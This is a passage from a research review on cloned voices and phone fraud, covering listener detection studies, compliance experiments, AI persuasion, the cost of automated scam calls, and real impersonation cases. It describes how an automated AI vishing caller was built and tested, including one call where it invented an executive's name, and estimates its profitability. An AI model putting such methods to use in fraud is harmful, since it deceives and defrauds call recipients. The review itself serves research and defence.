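
Suppose a different group had also called 58% of the clones human, but had accepted 95% of the real voices. Their *d′* would be about 1.44 and their accuracy 68.5%. They would mistake clones for humans as often as the actual listeners did, but would be far better at telling the two apart. If they had accepted only 50% of the real voices, the clones would have sounded more human than the real voices. The researchers looked for this effect, which others have reported for computer-generated faces, but did not find it overall.

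The table shows the results of the same calculation for the main experiments. The calculation uses each group's average rates, so some values differ from published ones that average individual scores.

| Experiment | Real voices called human | Artificial voices called human | *d′* | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 67.8% | 27.0% | 1.07 | 70% |
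| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 67.4% | 39.2% | 0.73 | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 81% | 41% | 1.11 | 70% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in a mixed set | 72% | 70% | 0.06 | 51% |

Generic voices, which ElevenLabs had generated without copying anyone in particular, were much easier to detect than clones. Queen Mary University of London's headline, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, therefore fits only the clones.

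The table also shows how much listeners' answers depend on the other voices they hear. All three Queen Mary experiments used the same 40 real recordings. Listeners called 81% of them human when the other voices were generic, 62% when the others were clones, and 72% when the others were a mix of both. Good clones seem to have made people doubt real voices. For the mixed experiment, the paper reports a *d′* of 2.93 for telling generic voices from real ones. This is probably an error, because the paper's rates of 72% and 39% give a value of about 0.86.

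Barrington and Lavan both used ElevenLabs, yet their listeners scored 64% and 52% respectively. Preparation may explain part of the gap. Lavan's team regenerated clones that had obvious faults, then removed background noise and breaths from every clip, real or cloned. Regenerating faulty clones was reasonable because an impostor who sends a voicemail can also discard bad attempts, though an impostor on a live call cannot screen each sentence first. Removing noise and breaths took away some of the signs that might have identified the real speakers.

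### When the words are a scam

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used scam scripts because neutral sentences are an odd way to test fraud detection. They wrote the openings of four calls: a bank fraud, a tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Two men and two synthetic voices delivered them, each script once calmly and once urgently, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two listeners judged whether each clip was human or AI.

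In one study, listeners correctly identified voices as human or AI only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They were often moderately or highly confident in their wrong answers. Many relied on pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a real person, but the researchers had written the same "uhs" and "ums" into the scripts for both kinds of voice.

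Bhatti and colleagues describe the sensitivity as near zero, but accuracy of 37.5% on a balanced set implies a *d′* of about −0.6. That would mean listeners heard some difference between the voices but tended to misjudge which were human. People reading scripted hesitations aloud can sound stilted, which might have made the human speakers seem artificial. With only four voices, one unusual speaker could also have changed the result considerably. The synthetic voices were generic commercial ones, not copies of anyone, so the experiment tested whether voices sound human and provides no evidence on whether people would mistake a clone for someone they know.

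### Can people learn to hear the difference?

Short training has helped little so far. Before the test, Mai and colleagues played half of their listeners five clips labelled as fake. This raised their accuracy by about four percentage points, with each answer weighted by the listener's confidence in it. Listeners also did not improve over the 20 test clips, but nobody told them which answers were right.

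Yang and colleagues tried a longer session with 30 Mandarin speakers. The listeners judged 297 sentences, a third of them spoken by three real people and the rest by clones of those people. They then heard about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI", and judged 297 new sentences. Sensitivity rose from 0.27 to 0.34 for the better clones, which the researchers had fine-tuned on each speaker's voice, and from 0.51 to 0.76 for the rougher ones. Neither increase was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but a study of 30 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

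The training did shift the listeners' bias toward answering "AI". They may have become stricter about what counts as human, or they may just have learned from the labels that most of the voices were artificial.

Recordings of brain activity showed that after the training, but not before, listeners' brains responded differently to human and cloned speech at several points within half a second of the sound. Yang and colleagues suggest that better training might teach people to use this difference, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

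### Language and dialect

Listeners seem to detect cloned voices better in a language they know. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played 80 clips of about ten seconds to 28 native Spanish speakers, nearly all of whom knew no Japanese. Half of the clips were ElevenLabs clones. The listeners correctly judged 65.8% of the Spanish clips and 55.2% of the Japanese ones. Mai's English and Mandarin listeners, who were judging a language they spoke fluently, did about equally well, so the important factor is probably whether listeners know the language rather than which language it is.

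Listeners also did better with spontaneous speech, correctly judging 74.5% of clips from Spanish interviews but only 57.5% from Spanish audiobooks. López-Jareño and colleagues had expected this because spontaneous speech is full of hesitations, clicks and unfinished words that are hard to reproduce with cloning software. An impostor who uses text-to-speech in conversation may therefore be easier to catch than the audiobook figure suggests. Live voice conversion could remove the listener's advantage, since the hesitations would come from a real person.

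Dialect can affect listeners' bias toward answering "human" or "AI" without affecting their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell the two apart. For *Eh?*, Kirk (2025) recorded men speaking both standard Scottish English and the dialect of Dundee, then used AI software to give each speaker a new voice. Abertay University's *Study shows that AI can convincingly mimic regional dialects* gives "The doag had fev puppies" as the dialect version of "The dog had five puppies". Because the software worked from recordings, the dialect's rhythm and pronunciation probably came largely from a real speaker.

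Kirk found no significant difference between the dialects in how well 100 mostly Scottish listeners could tell cloned voices from real ones. But the listeners were biased towards answering "human", mainly when the speaker used Dundonian. He suggests that people do not expect technology to speak a local dialect, so they assume that anyone who does is real. A second group of 100, from southern and eastern England, were worse at telling the voices apart overall, and their bias was more even across the two dialects. Abertay University gives average scores of 57% for the Scottish group and 52% for the English group.

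In the Queen Mary experiments, British listeners were more likely to judge a British voice human than an American one, with no consistent difference between real voices and clones. A familiar accent may make a caller seem more genuine without helping the listener check.

In *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in MINDSET*, Kirk (2026) tested whether a short message could correct people's expectations. Telling Scottish listeners that AI can authentically reproduce Scottish accents and dialects made them answer "human" less often. A general warning about AI deception had no measurable effect unless it included that information. Each of the two experiments had 150 listeners.

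According to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, the message made people more suspicious but no better at telling the voices apart. Such listeners accept fewer clones but also doubt more real people. The university presents this sort of education as the most effective protection against AI voice scams, which goes well beyond the evidence, because Kirk measured how people labelled recordings and did not test whether anybody avoided a fraud. Extra suspicion could still be worthwhile if it leads people to check a caller's identity another way.

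### Does it help to know the speaker?

The few experiments on familiar voices do not settle whether knowing the speaker makes a clone easier or harder to detect.

López-Jareño and colleagues asked listeners whether they recognised the voices of the Spanish celebrities in the interview clips. Accuracy was 76.7% when they did and 73.9% when they did not, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers had expected a larger one, partly because accuracy in an earlier survey of 200 people was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones. With 28 listeners and 20 Spanish clips, the study could have missed a real benefit from recognising the voice. Recognising a singer or a newsreader is also very different from knowing a parent or a close colleague.

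In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of friends. Forty-seven of these participants rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence, and 47 strangers rated the same voices.

The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the real recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. They liked a clone more when they thought it sounded more like the person. Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning software may smooth out a speaker's accent and style, which could please a stranger but sound wrong to a friend.

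This is the best evidence here that familiar listeners notice things in a clone that strangers miss. But Rosi and colleagues measured impressions and did not ask anyone to detect a fake. A woman might find her friend's clone a little cold and still believe it was her friend, especially if the call were about something upsetting. To answer the question, an experiment would have to play real and cloned recordings of the same relatives to people who know them well, and report how often listeners judged each kind to be real.

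### What laboratory listening leaves out

Listeners in experiments on detecting artificial voices know that some of the voices are fake, and usually about half are. A person answering the phone hasn't been warned, and nearly all of their callers are real.

The accuracy figure from a balanced test does not predict how often a clone will succeed on the telephone. Suppose that 10 calls in 1,000 use a clone, and that the person answering performs like the listeners in the first Queen Mary clone experiment. They would suspect about 4 of the 10 clones and about 376 of the 990 real callers, so only about one suspicion in 90 would be correct. That many false alarms would be impractical in daily life, where people are presumably much more trusting and reject far fewer voices, both real and cloned.

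The sound also differs from that of a phone call, because these experiments mostly used clean recordings, which people heard through their own headphones, speakers or phones. The filtering on a telephone line makes real people harder to recognise and could also hide a clone's faults. A bad line may also make a real caller sound artificial, so the effect on sensitivity is hard to predict without testing.

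The tests also leave out stress. Bhatti's actors and synthetic voices spoke urgently, but no listener believed that their own bank account was at risk. Someone who thinks their child has been in an accident is probably paying more attention to the news than to the voice, and has no reason to rate how human it sounds. Testing whether people can detect a clone also doesn't measure whether they would do what the caller asks.

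None of the listeners in these experiments could interrupt the voice, ask about something only the real speaker would know, or hang up and ring back, as a person on a live call can. An awkward delay or a wrong answer might expose a clone that sounds perfect in a ten-second clip. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how well people can detect a clone in conversation, if something makes them suspicious enough to ask questions.

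*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a small study of seven pairs of relatives or friends, came closer to real conditions. It staged scam calls in which one person in each pair answered a call from a number they trusted and heard a clone of the other's voice. The combination was highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work particularly well in a family emergency. The study had 14 participants and did not compare the cloned calls with genuine ones, so it cannot provide a detection rate. It also cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the number, which may have convinced some people before they heard a word.

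## Does a trusted voice make people comply?

A caller who sounds like a relative still has to get the listener to do something, such as send money or read out a password. Recognising the voice may make people more willing to help. But a fraudulent call also has a script, the story the caller tells and the request it leads to. A good script can work in a stranger's voice. Researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence on scripts, but very little on what a familiar voice adds.

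### A survey of 4,100 Americans

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, run by a team based mostly at Harvard and Meta. The team recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet, and randomly assigned each person to one of 37 conditions, with about 110 people in each. Participants heard one recording of a call, or read a transcript, then rated the caller and said whether they would do as the caller asked. The team also interviewed 12 people at length.

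The five scam scenarios were two account-support calls in the names of MasterCard and Gmail, a request for a donation, and two appeals to family feeling, "Police-Grandma" and "sister-in-distress". The AI voices came from Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's voice mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs, and human voices served as a comparison. In neutral recordings with no scam, Sesame's voice and a voice cloned with ElevenLabs sounded as human to participants as a real person's.

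Overall, 16.5% of participants said that they would comply or were unsure. The team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, compares the scenarios by their odds, which are the number of people who might comply divided by the number who would not. Compared with the MasterCard scam, the odds were about 3 times as high for the donation request, 3.1 times for the police call and 5.33 times for the sister in distress, whose voice was an ElevenLabs clone. The sister's call had the highest compliance rate in the study, 36.1%, which is a little under four times the rate of roughly 10% that the odds ratio implies for the MasterCard scam.

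The 36.1% is based on what people predicted they would do with no money at risk, and they may act differently in a real emergency. It also includes those who were unsure, some of whom would presumably have hung up or rung someone else. Most importantly, participants heard a clone of a stranger's voice, not their own sister's, so this condition mainly shows how well a frightening family story works.

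The cloned sister's 36.1% was 3.5 percentage points above the 32.6% for the donation scam in a human voice. With about 110 people per condition, chance alone could move a figure like 36.1% by about nine points either way, so the stranger asking for charity did about as well as the clone posing as family.

### Suspicious, but not discerning

Participants also judged whether the caller was human or AI. They correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, but this is weak evidence of good detection because they recognised human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time.

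The measure *d′*, which separates the ability to tell voices apart from a general leaning towards one answer, makes the problem clear. Listeners called 29.7% of the AI voices human. Combining that with the lowest and highest rates for human voices gives:

$$d'_{\text{low}} = z(0.243) - z(0.297) \approx -0.697 + 0.533 \approx -0.16$$

$$d'_{\text{high}} = z(0.458) - z(0.297) \approx -0.105 + 0.533 \approx 0.43$$

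At the low end, listeners accepted AI voices as human slightly more often than they accepted real human voices. On a set with equal numbers of each, they would have been right between 47% and 58% of the time. Their bias, *c*, comes out between 0.32 and 0.62, where a positive value means they leaned towards answering "AI". These values are rough, because the 70.3% is an average over different models and scenarios, but they show that listeners tended to suspect human and AI voices alike. Lavan's listeners, who heard neutral sentences, leaned towards answering "human".

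What the callers said probably caused much of the suspicion. Participants rated callers in scam recordings as less human, less trustworthy and less persuasive than callers in neutral ones, and ratings based only on written transcripts showed the same pattern.

Experience with AI did not help people detect AI voices. Frequent users detected 51.2% of them, and people who had never used AI detected 54.4%. Both figures are well below the overall rate of 70.3%, so the researchers probably calculated them from a different set of answers, perhaps one that included transcripts, for which detection was 53.0%.

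The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller, whether or not they thought the caller was human. Heiding and colleagues take this as a sign that the message and its delivery matter more than a perfect voice. They may be right, but the finding is partly circular because participants both rated the caller's persuasiveness and predicted their own response. People who expect to comply with a caller are likely to describe that caller as persuasive.

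### A machine that answers back

*Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested an automated caller that, unlike a recording, can respond to questions and objections. The system, ViKing, transcribes what the other person says, has a language model write a reply and speaks it in a ready-made synthetic voice. The voices were not clones of anyone the participants knew.

The researchers recruited 240 people online to play the secretary of a fictional company and gave them made-up information about it, some of it confidential. Each secretary took three phone calls from ViKing without knowing the caller was a machine. Two calls were harmless. In the third, ViKing posed as the chief executive of a partner firm to get the company chief's direct number, as a human resources representative to get the secretary's social security number, or as IT support to get a password. Four groups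 of 60 received increasingly strong warnings beforehand. The table shows how many of the 20 people in each cell gave the information away.

| Warning before the calls | Chief's number, to a "partner chief executive" | Social security number, to "human resources" | Password, to "IT support" | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only told to be professional | 18 | 14 | 14 | 77% |
| Told not to share confidential information | 17 | 10 | 8 | 58% |
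| Given examples of what not to share | 8 | 8 | 7 | 38% |
| Also told of earlier attacks on the company | 6 | 8 | 6 | 33% |

In all, 124 people (52%) disclosed something they should have protected. The warnings helped, especially when they named the information at risk. This evidence is more useful than Kirk's finding that a message about AI accents made listeners more cautious, because here the warnings changed what people did. The researchers ran the four groups one after another, so other factors could have contributed, but the drop from 77% to 33% is too large to confidently attribute to timing.

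Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing, 48 put the caller off by offering to transfer the call or asking for the request by email. They could do this without deciding whether the voice was real, and ViKing then hung up. In another call, a participant asked whether ViKing knew the chief executive's name. It invented one, and the participant ended the call.

Many people gave information to a caller they suspected was artificial. After the researchers revealed that the callers were machines, 82% of participants (about 197 people) said they had suspected this immediately or after a few exchanges. Even if the other 43 all disclosed something, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed information must have been among the 197. Some of them may have exaggerated their suspicion in hindsight, and the question was not specifically about the fraudulent call. Participants could also have suspected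 a machine without suspecting fraud.

Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying their percentages to real life. The participants had nothing of their own to lose and were assigned to help callers, which may have raised the disclosure rate. But they had also signed up for studies that might deceive them, which may have made them warier than an ordinary secretary.

The researchers found that longer calls succeeded less often, and suggest that time gives people more chances to notice a fraud. A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that ViKing ended a call once the fraud succeeded, which kept successful calls short. They averaged 92 seconds, compared with 109 for all fraudulent attempts.

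### A known voice from a known number

Neither experiment used a voice that the participant trusted. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* did, but its 14 participants also saw a trusted number on every call, so the effect of the voice alone remains unknown.

A caller ID can persuade people even when the voice is unfamiliar. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) ran ten experiments in which they made phishing calls to 3,000 people at a university over one working week. The recipients did not know about the study, so their reactions were more realistic than those of paid volunteers. A spoofed caller ID significantly increased the chance that someone would reveal their social security number.

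Participants' explanations support this finding, with some qualifications. ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reports that those who entered digits and later answered a survey said the company's caller ID had helped convince them, but most also said they were suspicious. Some of the experiments used calls about taxes, and most people who answered the survey about those calls already knew that the American tax agency would not phone them that way. A foreign accent made some of them more suspicious.

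Caller ID can also influence victims when the number doesn't belong to anyone they know. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* notes that many real impostors posing as the tax agency displayed a Washington area code or a toll-free number, which fits their claim to be calling from the agency. Victims see the number before they hear anything, so it can affect whether they answer and what they expect to hear.

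An experiment could separate the influence of the voice from that of the phone number by giving every participant the same script and varying the two independently. One group would hear a clone of a relative's voice from the relative's number, and another would hear the clone from an unknown number. Two more groups would hear a stranger's voice, one from each number. The experiment would need many more than 14 people. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 20% to 30%, it would need about 290 people in each of the two groups being compared. Four groups would require more than 1,100 people, each with a relative willing to have their voice cloned.

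### Voice or script?

There is a strong case that the script makes people comply. In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, the same five AI voice models delivered the MasterCard, Gmail and donation scams, but the odds of compliance were roughly three times as high for the donation story as for the MasterCard one. ViKing got confidential information from half of its listeners with ready-made voices. Written messages can also succeed. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 people in four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who received personalised messages written by human experts and 54% of those who received messages that an AI system wrote by itself. These percentages cannot be compared with those for telephone calls, because clicking a link commits people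 to much less than a bank transfer does, but the gap shows how much a tailored message can achieve.

In longer frauds, the script may be weeks of conversation. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, writes that scammers already use AI to polish their language and help with their banter. A stranger who builds trust this way doesn't need to imitate anyone's voice.

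Evidence that a realistic voice helps an attacker is weaker. Figueiredo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.195 between how realistic participants thought the voice was and whether the attack on them succeeded. Perceived realism therefore accounted for only about 4% of the variation in success ranks. Participants rated the voice after the calls, so having trusted the caller could have raised their ratings.

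A poor synthetic voice can make a call less convincing than the same words in writing. In interviews, several people told Heiding and colleagues that the sound of an AI-generated call made them suspicious, and that the words seemed less artificial when written. In the survey, people also identified AI more often from recordings than from transcripts.

These findings don't show that a trusted voice makes little difference, because the strong evidence comes from experiments with strangers' voices or no voices. The results would look much the same even if a relative's clone doubled compliance. How much the voice matters also depends on the script. A donation request works in almost anyone's voice, but a call that begins "Mum, it's me" fails within seconds if the mother hears a stranger. Cloning may therefore matter most by making such scripts usable.

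#### Persuasion by text

If scripts matter so much, an AI system that argues better than a person might be dangerous in any voice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 typed conversations, on whether AI systems are more persuasive than people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. On average, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than champion debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

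The advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, which would help a fraudster.

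Much of this advantage might disappear on the telephone. Saying 294 words takes nearly two minutes at a normal pace, and few people would listen to a stranger that long without interrupting. Figueiredo and colleagues told ViKing to be brief, yet its replies averaged more than 15 seconds in about half the calls, and one participant called it "too wordy". If the AI system that beat the debaters had to keep its replies short enough for a phone call, it would probably perform more like the restricted one.

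Hackenburg's final experiment is closer to fraud because it involved money. After a typed conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, an AI system raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. The researchers did not restrict the AI system's speed, so its lead might shrink in speech. Giving away pennies from a bonus is also much easier than sending savings to someone who claims to be in trouble. Still, the experiment shows that an AI system can get people to act as well as agree. In the debating experiments, most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months later, but a fraudster only needs the victim to stay persuaded until the payment goes through.

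### An order from a superior

A request from a superior works differently from a plea for help. An accounts manager who oversees an AI payments agent may think a transfer is odd but approve it anyway, because the chief executive asked for it and refusing could be awkward or risky.

None of the experiments described here used the voice of a participant's own superior. In the closest comparison, ViKing posed as the chief executive of a partner firm and obtained the direct number from 49 of 80 people (61%). The human resources caller succeeded with 50% and IT support with 44%. Rank may have helped, but the requests also differed. A telephone number seems less dangerous to share than a password, so people might have given it to a junior employee just as readily.

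Some participants seem to have felt pressure to help. When Figueiredo and colleagues asked participants why they had shared or withheld information, the most common answer, from 35%, was that they "felt somewhat obliged or interested". That answer combines two very different reasons, obligation and curiosity. More revealingly, one participant said they worked for an IT company that never gives out its chief executive's direct line, especially to a caller who doesn't know the executive's name, but they gave ViKing the number anyway. Afterwards they were not sure they had done the right thing.

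Tu's tax calls suggest that authority alone does not guarantee obedience. A tax agency has more legal power over most people than their employer does, yet many recipients dismissed the calls because they knew the agency did not work that way. Employees may find an impostor with their chief executive's voice harder to dismiss in a company where executives regularly ring staff with urgent instructions than in one where every payment goes through a written system. This is an inference from calls by outsiders. Researchers could test it by sending employees the same request in their own manager's cloned voice (with the manager's consent), in a stranger's voice and in writing, and recording how many people carried it out and how many checked first.

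### What automated calls cost

A human fraudster can hold only one conversation at a time, which has limited telephone fraud more than email fraud. Heiding and colleagues estimated how much a fraudster would earn if AI models made the calls instead. A fraudster who paid a human caller American wages would lose $27 an hour. Using Llama, OpenAI's voice mode or Play.AI would also lose money, while using Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs would earn roughly $1 to $3 an hour.

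Building the system would take about 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour, or $16,120. The researchers estimate that ElevenLabs would recover this after 226 days of continuous calling, Gemini after 282 and Sesame after 655. If "continuous" means 24 hours a day on a single line, the hourly profits are:

$$\frac{16{,}120}{226 \times 24} \approx \$2.97 \qquad \frac{16{,}120}{282 \times 24} \approx \$2.38 \qquad \frac{16{,}120}{655 \times 24} \approx \$1.03$$

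The figures are therefore consistent with each other, but the assumption of calling day and night is generous, because people are unlikely to answer at three in the morning. With eight hours of calls a day, one line would take from nearly two years to more than five years to pay for itself. The main attraction of automation is that a fraudster could run many lines at once. Ten lines calling around the clock would recover the cost in 23 to 66 days, if each remained as profitable as the first.

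The uncertainty about hourly profit is more serious than that about development costs. The margin is only $1 to $3, so replacing blocked telephone numbers could eliminate it, as could a modest fall in the share of people who actually pay. If each call loses money, running more lines increases the loss. Survey answers are an unreliable basis for estimating how many people would pay, especially when "unsure" counts as compliance.

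Cheaper technology would have the opposite effect. ViKing's fraudulent calls cost 38.5 cents each on average. At success rates of 77% and 33%, the researchers put the cost of each successful attack at $0.50 to $1.16, assuming the people called pick up and are willing to talk. An hour of back-to-back calls would cost about $12.70, 72% of it for speech generation. Halving the price of speech generation would save more than $4.50 an hour, which is more than the entire profit Heiding and colleagues estimated. The comparison is approximate because the two systems used different models and prices, but it suggests that falling prices could quickly turn a marginal business into a good one.

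The comparison with human callers also depends on where those callers work. They look expensive at American wages, but a call centre in a poorer country would lose less or might make a profit. Heiding replied in an online discussion that the team's earlier work on email had found AI more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries. That result may not hold for phone calls, which need speech generation and phone lines as well as text.

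These estimates apply to mass calling, in which a caller tries thousands of strangers and most refuse. An impostor who clones a finance director's voice to obtain a single large transfer could pay for a human caller and weeks of preparation, so a few dollars an hour would not affect the decision.

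## What have impostors done with cloned voices so far?

The biggest losses blamed on cloned voices come from carefully prepared frauds against companies. Impostors have also used cloned voices to discourage people from voting, to approach politicians and to threaten people with arrest.

The evidence that a voice was cloned is strongest when someone kept a recording and a specialist analysed it. An official statement is weaker, unless the officials explain how they know. A victim's memory of an unrecorded call is the weakest evidence, because people often misjudge whether a voice is artificial even when they are listening for it.

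### Company heads

In 2019, the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his superior at the German parent company. The caller asked for an urgent payment to a Hungarian supplier, and the executive sent about $243,000. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) calls this the first widely reported fraud of its kind and says the money reached Mexico through a Hungarian shell account. The paper identifies the victim as the chief financial officer, but the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, told the Wall Street Journal that it was the chief executive.

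The impostor rang again to ask for a second payment. The executive refused because a promised reimbursement had not arrived and the call was coming from an Austrian number. The insurer believed that the fraudsters had used commercial voice software. Its evidence was that the executive remembered a slight German accent and a familiar melody in the voice, but a good mimic could also have produced both.

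A much larger fraud in 2020 is usually known as the UAE bank case. A branch manager in Hong Kong heard what he took to be a director's voice, read forged emails that supported the caller's story, and authorised transfers of $35 million, which nobody stopped in time. Some details have changed in the retelling. Forbes, which found the case in an American court filing, says that the manager worked for a Japanese company and that investigators suspected at least 17 people. Erukude and colleagues describe the victim as a UAE bank and count 17 transfers. The United Arab Emirates led the investigation, and its officials told the American authorities that the fraudsters had used "deep voice" technology, but no analysis of a recording has been published to support this.

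Arup, a British engineering company, lost about $25 million in 2024, mainly because of fake video. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but made the transfers after joining a video meeting in which the officer and several colleagues seemed to be present. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police said that everyone else in the meeting was fake, and Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

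Erukude and colleagues conclude from the Arup case that fraudsters can fake signs of a live person, such as blinking and smiling. But a senior police officer thought the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing footage. If so, the people on screen could not have answered an unexpected question, and the case provides little evidence about live cloning.

A Ferrari executive foiled an impostor the same year by asking an unexpected question. He had received messages and then a call from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asking for help with a confidential acquisition. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* describes how the executive became suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recently recommended to him. The caller could not answer, and Ferrari lost nothing. The evidence that the voice was cloned is the executive's impression of the call.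 He reportedly found the imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent convincing but noticed a slightly metallic tone.

The largest loss may be more recent. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) mentions in passing that a private bank transferred $108 million after scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner in February. That is more than the British, Hong Kong and Arup losses combined. Cole does not say who identified the clone or whether the bank recovered any of the money.

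### Public officials

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former head of the state's Democratic Party. Recipients complained, and the state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. Nobody lost money, and it is hard to know whether the call kept anyone from voting.

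The evidence of cloning is stronger here than in any of the company cases. Recordings survived, and specialists who analysed them concluded that the voice was artificial. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, then admitted arranging the calls, and a magician said Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million for spoofing the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The case also helped prompt an FCC ruling on AI voices in automated calls. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He did not deny that the voice was cloned, but argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, and that he had wanted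 to warn people about AI.

Other impostors have approached officials privately. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists public warnings of 15 May and 19 December 2025 about people posing as senior American officials. In May, the FBI described text messages and AI-generated voice messages sent to current and former officials and their contacts. After gaining a target's trust, the impostors sent a link, supposedly to continue the conversation on another platform, and used it to get into the target's accounts. An impostor who controls a real official's account can then write to all of that official's contacts without needing a voice. By December, the FBI had traced similar activity back to 2023. The warnings do not explain how investigators identified each voice as artificial.

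In June 2025, someone posed as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. According to a State Department cable that reached the press, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department called the voice AI-generated and believed the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. Officials said the attempts failed. The impostor used voicemails, which avoided live conversation with people who might have met Rubio.

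### Police officers

Callers posing as police officers often claim that the victim has missed jury duty or is wanted on a warrant, and must pay immediately to avoid arrest. In October 2026, the sheriff's office in Osceola County, Florida, warned that such callers were using cloned voices of its staff. In one voicemail, the caller identified himself as Steve Moser, a captain who works at the office. The impostor also used Moser's photograph from the office's website, according to Gazeta News' *Golpe com inteligência artificial clona voz de capitão da polícia na Flórida* (2026).

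Fox 35 Orlando's *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* reports that at least 40 people in the county had received calls from a supposed deputy in recent months, and that the office knew of nobody who had paid. Gazeta News instead reports that police had recorded about 40 false-warrant and jury-duty incidents in 2026. Neither figure means that police identified 40 clones. The Moser voicemail is the only one the news stories describe in any detail.

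The evidence that software copied Moser's voice is a statement by Sheriff Chris Blackmon, who told Fox 35 Orlando, "It's his voice, his face", and said that the whole thing was AI. Blackmon has good grounds for calling it an impersonation, because Moser's colleagues know how he sounds and Moser can say whether he left the message. But someone would have to analyse the recording to rule out a human mimic. Perry Carpenter, a cybersecurity specialist, showed a local television station that he could make a convincing imitation from audio on the internet. He estimates that some tools need five seconds of speech and others about 20, according to Gazeta News. His demonstration makes Blackmon's explanation plausible but provides no evidence about how the callers made this voicemail.

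Most residents have probably never heard Captain Moser speak, but an impostor might still clone his voice in case a suspicious resident looks him up. The resident would find a real officer, the same photograph and perhaps a video in which he sounds like the caller. This explanation is an inference.

The jury-duty story also works without a cloned voice. Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say* describes an earlier case in the same county, in which a woman in her fifties sent a caller $34,000 in Bitcoin. The sheriff's office warned about spoofed numbers but did not mention cloned voices. In Leon County, also in Florida, one victim of a police impersonator lost $500,000 in gold, according to WTXL's *A CRISIS WE HAVE TO ADDRESS*. Nobody knows how many people received cloned calls and how many received ordinary ones, so these losses do not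 show that cloned calls are less effective.

An impostor without a cloned voice can fail by ringing someone who knows the officer. KXXV's *Bell County couple turns the tables on scammers posing as sheriff's officials* reports that a caller told Michele Hercules, of Bell County, Texas, that he was Cliff Coleman, a deputy who was her neighbour and friend. She knew at once that he was not, and asked her husband to record the call. The couple lost nothing. A cloned voice might have made the impostor harder to detect, although Hercules could still have wondered why her neighbour was demanding money.

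Other sheriffs' offices have reported suspicious voices with less certainty:

- In Wake County, North Carolina, a sergeant confirmed that a voicemail used the name of a former deputy and sounded like him. ABC11's *Scammers clone Wake County deputy's voice in sophisticated phone scam* adds that scammers had been phoning the office to record officers saying their names and ranks. A scammer could clone a voice from such recordings, but could also just play them back.
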